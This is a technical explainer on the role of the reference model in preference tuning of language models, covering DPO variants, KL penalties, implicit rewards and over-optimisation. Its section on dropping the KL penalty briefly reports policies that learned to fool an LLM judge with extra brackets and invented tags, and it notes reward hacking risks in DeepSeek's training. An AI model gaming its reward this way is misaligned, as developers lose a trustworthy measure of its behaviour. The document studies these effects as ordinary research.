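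Soft updates keep the reference even closer to the policy. At α = 0.6, one of the recommended settings, blending after every step makes the latest policy 60% of the reference and the one before it another 24%. The reference is on average less than one step old just after each blend, so hardly any margin can build up against it. Every pair should then keep a weight close to 1/2 throughout training, and only the learning rate and the length of training would limit how far the policy moves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training library's version of TR-DPO, which blends only once every set number of steps. With an interval of several hundred steps, the same α gives a much older reference and a very different method.

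The guide also says that a fixed reference becomes stale because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the loss. That can happen in reinforcement learning, but the DPO loss has no KL term. In DPO, the weights shrink instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that this flattens the loss surface, and that if the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers are falling at that point, training may be unable to reverse the fall. They suggest that probability then goes to text outside the dataset. In a toy problem, averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved probability to such text, while TR-DPO reduced it and made the preferred sequences more likely.

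This is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Razin and colleagues, in which preferred answers become less likely because of how the network represents tokens, and the reference affects only the shape of the loss. Under their analysis, returning every weight to 1/2 would strengthen this displacement. The toy problem may lack the overlap between token vectors that causes displacement in language models.

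For Llama-3-8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues used α = 0.8 and τ = 32. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, and the new runs copied that paper's setup, so the smaller differences could come from details of the training. The 9-point gains on the base model are probably too large to explain that way. Soft updates did about as well as hard ones, even though at α = 0.8 the reference is nearly identical to the policy, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on comparing the policy with any particular earlier version.

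GPT-4 judged TR-DPO against DPO on dialogue and summaries, for three sizes of Pythia model. Hard updates won more often than they lost in five of six comparisons, and soft updates in three of six. For the smallest model, the TR-DPO paper also measured KL divergence from the original SFT model at several values of β. At the same divergence, TR-DPO's answers got higher quality scores than DPO's, and their quality peaked at a higher divergence. The paper concludes that lowering β isn't enough to match a moving reference, as Ackermann and colleagues later found for reinforcement learning.

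But Ackermann and colleagues tested TR-DPO on summarisation and found almost no benefit. Its win rate was 0.4 and 1.4 points lower than DPO's on the two Pythia models and 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on the two Qwen models. They speculate that resetting the reference helps little here because DPO has no separate reward model, and therefore no sharp peaks in reward to avoid. If that is right, TR-DPO's gains on Llama must have some other cause, such as a larger effective step size.

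### Resets in long reinforcement-learning runs

Reasoning models often train for thousands of steps on problems whose answers a program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that with a fixed reference, such training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty comes to dominate the objective. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a 2025 method from NVIDIA, resets the reference to prevent the stall.

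One possible cause of the imbalance is how GRPO computes its updates. If all sixteen sampled answers to a question are correct, each reward equals the group's mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The KL term still pulls the policy back toward the reference. As the policy solves more questions, this pull makes up a growing share of the gradient. The pull is zero immediately after a reset.

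R1-Zero, the first of two reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), was trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds, its accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the β/k result, 26 rounds at 0.001 are equivalent to one round with a β of about 0.00004. At this strength, though, resets mainly affect how training proceeds and hardly change the ideal optimum, because at β = 0.001 a reward difference of 1 already multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^1000. Even the first round's optimum would almost always answer correctly when the reference could produce a correct answer.

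DeepSeek used the same coefficient and interval in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 itself. In the second stage, it used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Keeping this phase short limits the total drift that a moving reference would otherwise allow.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reset the reference when validation scores dropped sharply or stopped improving, rather than at a fixed interval. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, which stores running averages of past gradients. The score on programming problems collapsed when the team extended the first run without a reset, so they reset and continued with the same settings, and the scores kept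 rising. Over all the runs, the model improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding.

These results show that the whole recipe works, but not how much the reference contributed. Later runs also added new data, penalised answers that failed to end, and changed the number of samples and the maximum length. Even the reset after the first run changed both the reference and the optimiser's state, and clearing that state could by itself have ended the instability.

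### What is left when every response has the same reference probability

A developer can also remove the reference. One way to describe the result is to imagine a reference that has no preferences, with N possible responses that each have probability 1/N. The KL divergence from it is

KL( π ‖ uniform ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( N · π(y|x) ) = log N − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x) is the policy's entropy. The penalised objective becomes

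E[r] − β · KL = E[r] + β · H(π) − β · log N.

The last term is a constant, so penalising divergence from a uniform reference is the same as adding an entropy bonus. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Soft Q-Learning and Soft Actor-Critic, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, are based on this equivalence. For answers A, B and C at β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, regardless of the probabilities the untuned model assigned.

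For text, the effect of a uniform reference depends on what it is uniform over. If it gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability, then each token adds log 50,000 − H to the divergence, where H is here the entropy of that one choice. This amount is between 0 and 10.8 nats, so the objective favours short responses, whereas a plain entropy bonus favours long ones. The two objectives differ by β · log 50,000 per token, so the total difference is constant only if all responses have the same length.

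### What reference-free losses use instead

If the reference is uniform over whole responses, every reference margin is zero, and DPO's loss reduces to −log σ(β · policy margin). Liu, Liu and Cohan found that this loss performs worse than ordinary DPO. Methods designed to work without a reference therefore add something to this loss.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which shares only its initials with Yang and colleagues' method, adds an imitation term:

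L = −log σ( β · policy margin ) − log π(y_w|x).

The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred response. Averaged over a dataset, it equals the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy, plus a constant. The loss therefore still penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference distribution, but a set of texts now defines that distribution. DPO allows the probability of preferred responses to fall, and this term also counteracts that.

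Two methods from around the time of DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, have a similar structure. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, SLiC-HF's ranking term falls to zero once the policy margin reaches a set value δ, while RRHF ranks several responses by their log-probability per token. Both add an imitation term. In SLiC-HF, the imitated text can be the best of several answers from the SFT model, so that model still influences training through its answers.

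ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so there is no finished SFT model to serve as a reference. Let P(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and define its odds as P/(1 − P). The loss is

L = −log P(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] ),

where λ weights the preference term against imitation. SimPO has no imitation term. It averages log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

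L = −log σ( β · [ log P(y_w) − log P(y_l) ] − γ ).

Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −0.6. Their total log-probabilities are −50 and −30.

| Preference term | Value inside σ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at the start of training | 0 | 0.50 |
| No reference, β = 0.1 (also CPO) | −2.0 | 0.88 |
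| ORPO | +0.24 | 0.44 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −0.8 | 0.69 |

Without a reference, the preferred response starts 20 nats behind in the loss just because it is longer. In DPO, the reference model has nearly the same gap in log-probability between the two responses, so subtracting it removes nearly all of this penalty. ORPO and SimPO instead average log-probabilities over tokens. This is a cruder correction because it adjusts for length but not for other things that make a good response improbable, such as a rare name that the answer needs.

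SimPO's γ replaces the reference margin. DPO sets a separate starting point for each pair, while SimPO gives every pair the same target. With the values in the table, the weight falls to 1/2 when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token, however hard that is for a given pair. Since the loss has neither a reference nor an imitation term, the policy stays near its starting point only if the learning rate is low and training is short. (Clipping the reference margin, as HyPO does, is a partial removal that affects only pessimistic pairs.)

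### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers

Several well-known reinforcement learning recipes of 2025 dropped the KL penalty, the best known being DAPO, a method for training reasoning models. According to *Scaling Up RL*, they dropped it because a model naturally moves far from its starting point when it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so a penalty on distance works against the purpose of training. Also, a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, unlike a reward model trained on the reference's samples. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model during training.

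*Scaling Up RL* argues that the first reason applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Its own starting model could already write coherent reasoning. Without any countermeasure, the entropy of that model's outputs dropped steeply early in training, meaning they became less varied. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, slowed the drop, as did DAPO's looser limit on how much an update can raise an unlikely token's probability. The final recipe used both.

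This limit is part of the clipping that PPO and GRPO also use. The update divides the policy's current probability for a token by its probability when the policy sampled the response. *Scaling Up RL* stops pushing a token's probability up once this ratio passes 1.4. The methods without a KL penalty therefore still compare the policy with an earlier version of itself, but one that is only a few updates old. The limit resets with each new batch, so the policy can move any distance over a whole run.

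In small experiments, a recent copy of the policy can serve as the reference for a full KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, so there was no meaningful starting model to stay near. It penalised GRPO for diverging from the copy that had generated the current samples. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rate rose during training when the reward came only at the end. The penalty kept the policy close to that copy while training reused the samples for several updates.

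Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty on grade-school maths problems. In one version, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged them after being given the correct solution. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
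| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty brought no benefit and hurt the smaller model. When the judge supplied it, the larger model without a penalty ended up far worse than before training. Policies trained this way learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. The comparison is somewhat biased against the KL penalty, because its coefficient of 0.05 came from other experiments and is 50 times DeepSeek's. Still, the results suggest that a developer can safely drop the penalty only if the reward stays accurate on whatever outputs the policy learns to produce.

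Rewards can mislead even when a program assigns them. On harder maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, from 87.0% to 87.9%, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. The checker made no errors here, but the average reward doesn't distinguish gains on easy questions from gains on hard ones.

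Among large open models from 2025, Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as having dropped the KL penalty, and Kimi K2 as having kept it for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* still applies a penalty of 0.001 when it trains language models on grade-school maths.

### The starting model as an unstated reference

The starting model still influences the trained policy when the KL penalty is removed. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) reports that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from its own samples, tends to stay near its starting model even without the penalty. Among the many policies that solve a new task, it tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model. It also preserves more of the model's existing abilities than supervised fine-tuning does.

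The earlier maths problem, which has a common solution (probability 0.300 at the start of training) and a rare one (0.003), shows how this can happen. Many policies always answer it correctly, but some are further from the starting policy than others.

| Policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| Common solution 99%, rare solution 1% | 1.19 |
| Common solution always | 1.20 |
| Rare solution always | 5.81 |

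The first policy is the closest to the starting policy among those that never answer wrongly. The penalised optimum approaches it as β goes to zero and, by the β/k result, as the number of resets goes to infinity. Reinforcement learning samples the common solution 100 times as often as the rare one and reinforces what it samples, so it will almost certainly end near one of the first two policies. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the rare solution would lead to the third, because the demonstrations determine which policy it reaches.

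So the starting model still acts as a reference, though it appears in no term of the objective. If it had given the other solution higher probability, the trained policy would too, with the same rewards and algorithm. A developer who drops the penalty gives up control over the strength of this influence but still has to choose the starting model.

The tendency also doesn't limit how far the policy can move. It favours nearby policies only among those that earn the same reward. If strange text earns more, training moves toward it, as happened in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task.

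## Using the log-ratio to score answers after training

A tuned model doesn't need its reference to write answers, so developers can delete the reference when training ends. If they keep it, they can use the two models to score text from any source. Both models compute the log-probability of each candidate answer, and the answer with the largest log-ratio ranks first, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a prompt asks why bread rises, and the two models assign these log-probabilities to three candidate answers.

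| Answer | Tokens | Tuned model | Reference | Log-ratio | Tuned model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence | 10 | −12 | −10 | −2 | −1.20 |
| Full explanation with an error | 60 | −66 | −72 | +6 | −1.10 |
| Full, correct explanation | 60 | −75 | −90 | +15 | −1.25 |

The log-ratio puts the correct explanation first and the vague sentence last. The tuned model's probability alone gives the reverse order. It favours the vague sentence because of the bias towards short answers described earlier, which *SimPO* (2024) also points out. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but the correct explanation still comes last, perhaps because it names the species of yeast. Subtracting the reference's log-probability largely corrects for both effects.

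Scoring with the wrong reference can be as misleading as scoring without one. Suppose the developer has lost the original reference and substitutes a model trained on more biology, which assigns log-probabilities of −68 to the correct explanation and −70 to the one with the error. The log-ratios become −7 and +4, and the wrong explanation now ranks higher because the difference between the two untuned models outweighs what preference training changed.

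### Benchmarks with and without the reference

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of such scores. It has about 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. A model is right when it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test includes DPO models whose reference policy is available, and uses the log-ratio to score their answers.

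The largest Tulu 2 DPO model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1. The best reward model overall, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, scored 89.0. The gap was wider on test sets from older preference datasets, where the Tulu model got 52.8% and several classifiers got about 75%. Some classifiers had trained on data from the same sources, but Lambert and colleagues note that other high-scoring ones, such as the Starling models, had not.

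Developers don't always release the reference. In that case, *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, assumes that the reference gives every answer a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score reduces to the tuned model's log-probability, which reverses the ranking of the bread answers.

*RM-Bench* (2024) measured how much accuracy DPO models lose when they are scored without the reference. It tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and are unaffected by differences in style. The DPO models it tested had a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model as their reference. With the reference, four average accuracies ranged from 57.5% to 62.1%, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, each fell by between 6 and 14 points, to a range of 44.6% to 54.4%, and two were below 50%.

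Scores on any of these tests also depend heavily on the prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark.

### The log-ratio against a separate reward model

Published models differ in their data and starting models, so comparing them can't settle whether DPO models or classifiers score answers better. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward. *RM-Bench* found that DPO models beat classifiers trained on the same preferences, and suggests that the reference policy is the reason. Two studies that trained both from the same language models mostly found that classifiers did better.

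*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used two Gemma models and one Mistral model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each on one of three datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare chatbots), Anthropic's dialogue preferences, or UltraFeedback. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

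| Training data | Same dataset, log-ratio | Same dataset, reward model | Other datasets, log-ratio | Other datasets, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The log-ratio and a separate reward model score answers about equally well on familiar data. On other datasets, the accuracy of both drops by more than 10 points in most cases. The separate reward model has the higher average there for every combination of model and training data, but the difference of about 3 points is small compared with that drop.

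Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write new answers. The log-ratio did worse in both tests.

The log-ratio sometimes scores higher than a separate reward model. On RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Arena votes scored 60.1% with the log-ratio and 56.3% as a separate reward model. With the other two training sets, the separate reward model led by 6 to 7 points.

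### Same meaning, different tokens

One proposed reason for the gap is that DPO trains a single model both to judge answers and to write them, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard.

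A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a correct and an incorrect route. On new networks, its log-ratio identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But when asked to write a route, the model never produced a correct one. This is possible because an answer can have a high log-ratio and still be very improbable.

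The paper attributes the difference to how the two scores are computed. A reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole answer, which tends to encode meaning. The log-ratio adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token can lower that of another with a similar meaning.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" (probability 0.5), "certainly" (0.2), "no" (0.2) or "nope" (0.1). One training step on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no" raises the network's score for "yes" by 1 and lowers its score for "no" by 1.

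| Token | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.78 | +0.45 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.55 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.55 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.55 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but it has become less probable and has the same log-ratio as "nope". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general for one-token answers if training doesn't change the hidden representations. The log-ratio's accuracy then stays at chance on pairs of tokens absent from the training data, however long training continues. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations of good and bad answers differ consistently.

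Real answers are longer and training does change the representations, but an experiment with short sentences gave an even worse result. The preferred answers agreed with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: never"). On these wordings, the reward model and the log-ratio were both always right. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the reward model was still always right, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time because it had become too specific to the original wordings. That figure comes from only two paraphrases on each side.

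For a more realistic test, they trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. For the maths models, the row for new wording shows results on a different set of maths solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Log-ratio | Reward model |
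|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Maths | New wording | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The log-ratio does worse than a reward model when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar, with the largest gap in maths. It does better by 10 points when a model trained on chat is tested on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This pattern could partly reconcile their results with those of Lin and colleagues, whose datasets were mostly chat, so moving between them may resemble a change of wording more than a change of subject. But the log-ratio doesn't always do better in maths and code. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the Gemma model that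 Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback scored 72% with the log-ratio and 83% as a reward model. Lin and colleagues used far more training data than Razin and colleagues, which may matter.

The reference policy does not cause the sensitivity to wording. When Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models without one, the gap between these models and separate reward models remained.

### Labelling its own training data

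A DPO model and its reference can label new preference pairs without further human judgments. Lin and colleagues tested a version called iterative DPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each new prompt, a judge scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for another round of training. They started with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared two judges, the model's own log-ratio and a separate reward model, both trained on UltraFeedback. They evaluated the resulting models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

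| Judge | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own log-ratio | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Separate reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

Self-labelling added about 1 point in two rounds, while the separate reward model added nearly 4. These results come from one small model, but their direction is expected. As explained earlier, any policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. If the labels were sampled with the probabilities that the log-ratio predicts, and the reference stayed the same, the average DPO gradient would be zero. But the procedure always labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred, so training exaggerates the policy's existing preferences. A separate reward model can correct some of the policy's mistakes because it makes different ones.

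Errors in the reference accumulate here, because the labels shape the model that writes and scores the next answers. Without a reference, the highest-scoring answer would often be one of the shortest, and each round would train the model to write shorter answers. A developer who has just copied the current policy into the reference can't use the new reference for scoring, because every log-ratio is zero.

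### Scores for individual steps

Judging each step of a mathematical solution usually requires people or programs to label the steps, which takes much more work than checking the final answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids step labels by writing the reward for the whole solution as a log-ratio and training on whether the final answers are correct. A step's reward is then β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, which at the optimum equals the change in soft value across the step.

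In the earlier case, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, β = 0.5, and the reference solves the problem one time in eight. One solution starts with a good idea, after which the reference would succeed half the time. An arithmetic error then cuts that chance to 1 in 50, and the solution ends with a wrong answer.

| Point in the solution | Reference's chance of success | Soft value | Score of the step just taken |
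|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5% | 0.29 | |
| After the good idea | 50% | 0.72 | +0.42 |
| After the slip | 2% | 0.06 | −0.66 |
| Wrong final answer | 0% | 0 | −0.06 |

The scores add up to −0.29, the implicit reward of any wrong answer to this problem, and most of that total comes from the mistaken step. Training used only the fact that the final answer was wrong. In practice, the model has to learn from many solutions which steps tend to lead to failure, and it may give high or low scores to the wrong steps.

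Leaving out the reference did less harm in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* than on RM-Bench. The paper tried removing it from training, from scoring, or from both, and used the scores to pick the best of several sampled solutions. Neither removal consistently hurt the results. The probabilities of the untuned reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already worked well as scores. The paper explains that the reference already tends to assign higher probability to good steps.

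Subtracting the reference model's log-probability helps if its probabilities mostly reflect length and familiar phrasing, but discards useful information if they reflect correctness. Suppose the reference gives a correct next step a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.10, and tuning changes these to 0.66 and 0.11. Both steps have a log-ratio of 0.095, so the log-ratio can't distinguish them, even though the tuned model gives the correct step six times the probability of the wrong one.

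The paper also argues that removing the reference is harmless in theory, because a uniform reference contributes only a constant. This is true of a reference that is uniform over whole solutions but not of one that is uniform over tokens, as the previous section explained.

### Adding a log-ratio to another model

The log-ratio of one pair of models can also steer a third. A developer might have a small model in a tuned and an untuned version, and a large model that is too expensive to tune. At each step, the log-probability of every possible next token becomes

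log π_large + α · ( log π_small, tuned − log π_small, ref ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where α sets the strength of the steering. The three models need the same vocabulary of tokens. Applied to whole responses with α = 1, this is the optimal policy for the penalised objective, with the large model as the reference and the small pair's implicit reward as the reward. Applied one token at a time, it is only an approximation, because the small model's token scores depend on how the small model would continue, and the large model would continue differently.

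The small reference model is essential when the large model has knowledge that the small one lacks. Suppose the next token is a name, and the large model assigns probability 0.70 to the right name and 0.30 to a more familiar, wrong one. The small model assigns them 0.02 and 0.60, both before and after tuning, because tuning changed its style but not its knowledge.

| What steers the large model (α = 1) | Right name | Wrong name |
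|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% |
| Small tuned model with its own reference | 70% | 30% |
| Small tuned model without a reference | 7% | 93% |
| Small tuned model with an unrelated reference (0.10 and 0.30) | 19% | 81% |

With the right reference, the small model's ignorance cancels. Without it, the small model overrules the large one.

Drift, a 2025 method for adapting answers to individual users, steers text generation in a related way. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes it as mixing the token scores of several models, including a small one, with weights for attributes that the user seems to like. In the paper's tests on summaries, an AI judge that saw each user's past choices preferred Drift's output to the plain model's 66% to 69% of the time. The paper also notes that running extra models for every token slows generation.

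### The same model with and without an instruction

*EXACT* needs no second model. It uses a language model with an extra line in the prompt as the tuned policy, and the same model without that line as the reference. The line lists attributes such as "Concise" or "Formal", and the log-ratio measures how much more likely they make an answer:

log π(y | x, attributes) − log π(y | x).

This log-ratio can serve as an implicit reward with any attributes, but it may not match what a user wants, so the method has to find attributes that make it match. For each of the user's past choices, the method selects three of 42 attributes, one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the margin of the preferred answer over the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses its attributes.

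On PRISM, a dataset with about 20 comparisons per user, this method predicted users' choices 66% to 67% of the time with three different language models. The same models got 55% to 59% when the prompt included the user's history instead. Each run tested on a fifth of the comparisons from ten users, or only about 40 pairs, so single differences of a few points could easily be chance. In the test with summaries and an AI judge, *EXACT* beat the plain model 72% to 78% of the time, and Drift beat it 66% to 69% of the time.

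Yu and colleagues drop the reference from their selection rule and maximise log π(y_w | x, attributes) − log π(y_l | x, attributes). This doesn't affect which attributes are chosen for a single pair, because the plain model's margin is the same for all attributes. The omission matters when a user has seen the same prompt several times, because the method then compares different pairs and keeps only the attributes with the highest value.

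| Pair | Margin without attributes | Margin with its best attributes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | +32 | +2 |
| 2 | −10 | −2 | +8 |

With the reference, the method would keep the attributes from pair 2, which explain the user's choice much better, instead of those from pair 1, where the preferred answer may simply be shorter.

Ranking answers to a new prompt has the same problem. Suppose the plain model gives a long formal answer a log-probability of −60 and a short casual one −30, and an instruction to be formal changes these to −50 and −42. The log-ratios are +10 and −12, so the formal answer fits the instruction better, but the casual one is still more probable.

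The reference prompt is wrong if it differs from the other prompt in more than the instruction. A different layout or system message, for example, would also affect the log-ratio. Replacing the instruction line with neutral text of the same length would isolate the attributes better than removing the line.

### What a student learns from a teacher's log-ratio

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A developer can do this by rewarding the student with the teacher's log-ratio to some chosen reference, while penalising the student's divergence from its own starting point. With equal weights, the optimal student is proportional to

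π_start(y|x) · π_teacher(y|x) / π_chosen(y|x).

Answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Let the teacher be the earlier optimal policy at β = 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Before tuning, the teacher gave them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The student starts at 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10.

| Chosen reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's untuned version | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
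| The student's starting model | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| An unrelated model (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

If the reference is the teacher's untuned version, the student learns only what tuning changed in the teacher. It ends up with the same answer probabilities it would have if the developer had tuned it on the original rewards at β = 1. If the reference is the student's own starting model, the starting probabilities cancel and the student copies the teacher completely, including tendencies unrelated to preferences. It becomes more likely to give A, the worst answer, because the teacher gives A more often than the student did before training.

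Without a reference, C doesn't gain, although tuning made the teacher 3.4 times as likely to give it. The unrelated reference reverses the effect, so that A gains and C loses, because the teacher gives C less often than that reference does.

As in ordinary tuning, the student can't learn an answer that its starting model never produces. A small model that has lost rare answers through distillation is therefore a poor starting point for preference training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues for preference tuning before distillation, because methods such as DPO and KTO keep the tuned model close to its reference.

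## Whether staying close to the reference keeps outputs acceptable

Developers who penalise divergence from the reference usually expect a policy that stays close to a decent model to keep giving decent answers, even where the reward model is wrong. Whether they are right depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes and how good the reference was.

### The case for the reference as a standard

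A reward model learns from comparisons between particular texts, so its scores should be most reliable on similar texts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this idea into a bound. Suppose the reference wrote the texts that people compared, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. The average error on the tuned policy's responses is then at most

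ε · √( Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) ).

For answers A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the factor multiplying ε is 1.34 for the optimal policy at β = 1 and 3.16 for a policy that always gives C. This factor is at least e^(KL/2), so it grows quickly with KL. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, it is at least 148. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so at 10 nats the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.007. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the guarantee is useful only for small divergences.

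A finite KL divergence also rules out anything the reference would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider this the main safety advantage of KL over other measures of distance. The protection is much weaker for outcomes that are only rare, and a language model gives almost any text some probability. If the reference does something once in a million responses, a policy within 1 nat of it can do the same thing in up to 9.5% of responses, and a policy within 10 nats in up to 76%.

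### Reward and the square root of the divergence

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The soft value offers one explanation. As explained earlier, no policy's average reward minus β · KL can exceed the soft value. If the rewards of the reference's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the soft value lies σ²/(2β) above their mean. A policy with a KL divergence of K can therefore gain at most σ²/(2β) + β · K over the reference. This holds for every β, and the limit is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

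gain ≤ σ · √(2K).

The optimal policy reaches this limit. With σ = 1, a gain of 2 takes 2 nats and a gain of 4 takes 8.

The limit applies to whichever reward the policy is maximising, which may differ from what people want. To measure the difference, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimised policies against those, and checked the results with the large model. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. Writing d for √KL, they found that two formulas fitted the true gain:

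best-of-n sampling: gain = d · (a − b · d),

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d).

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Under the first formula, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance.

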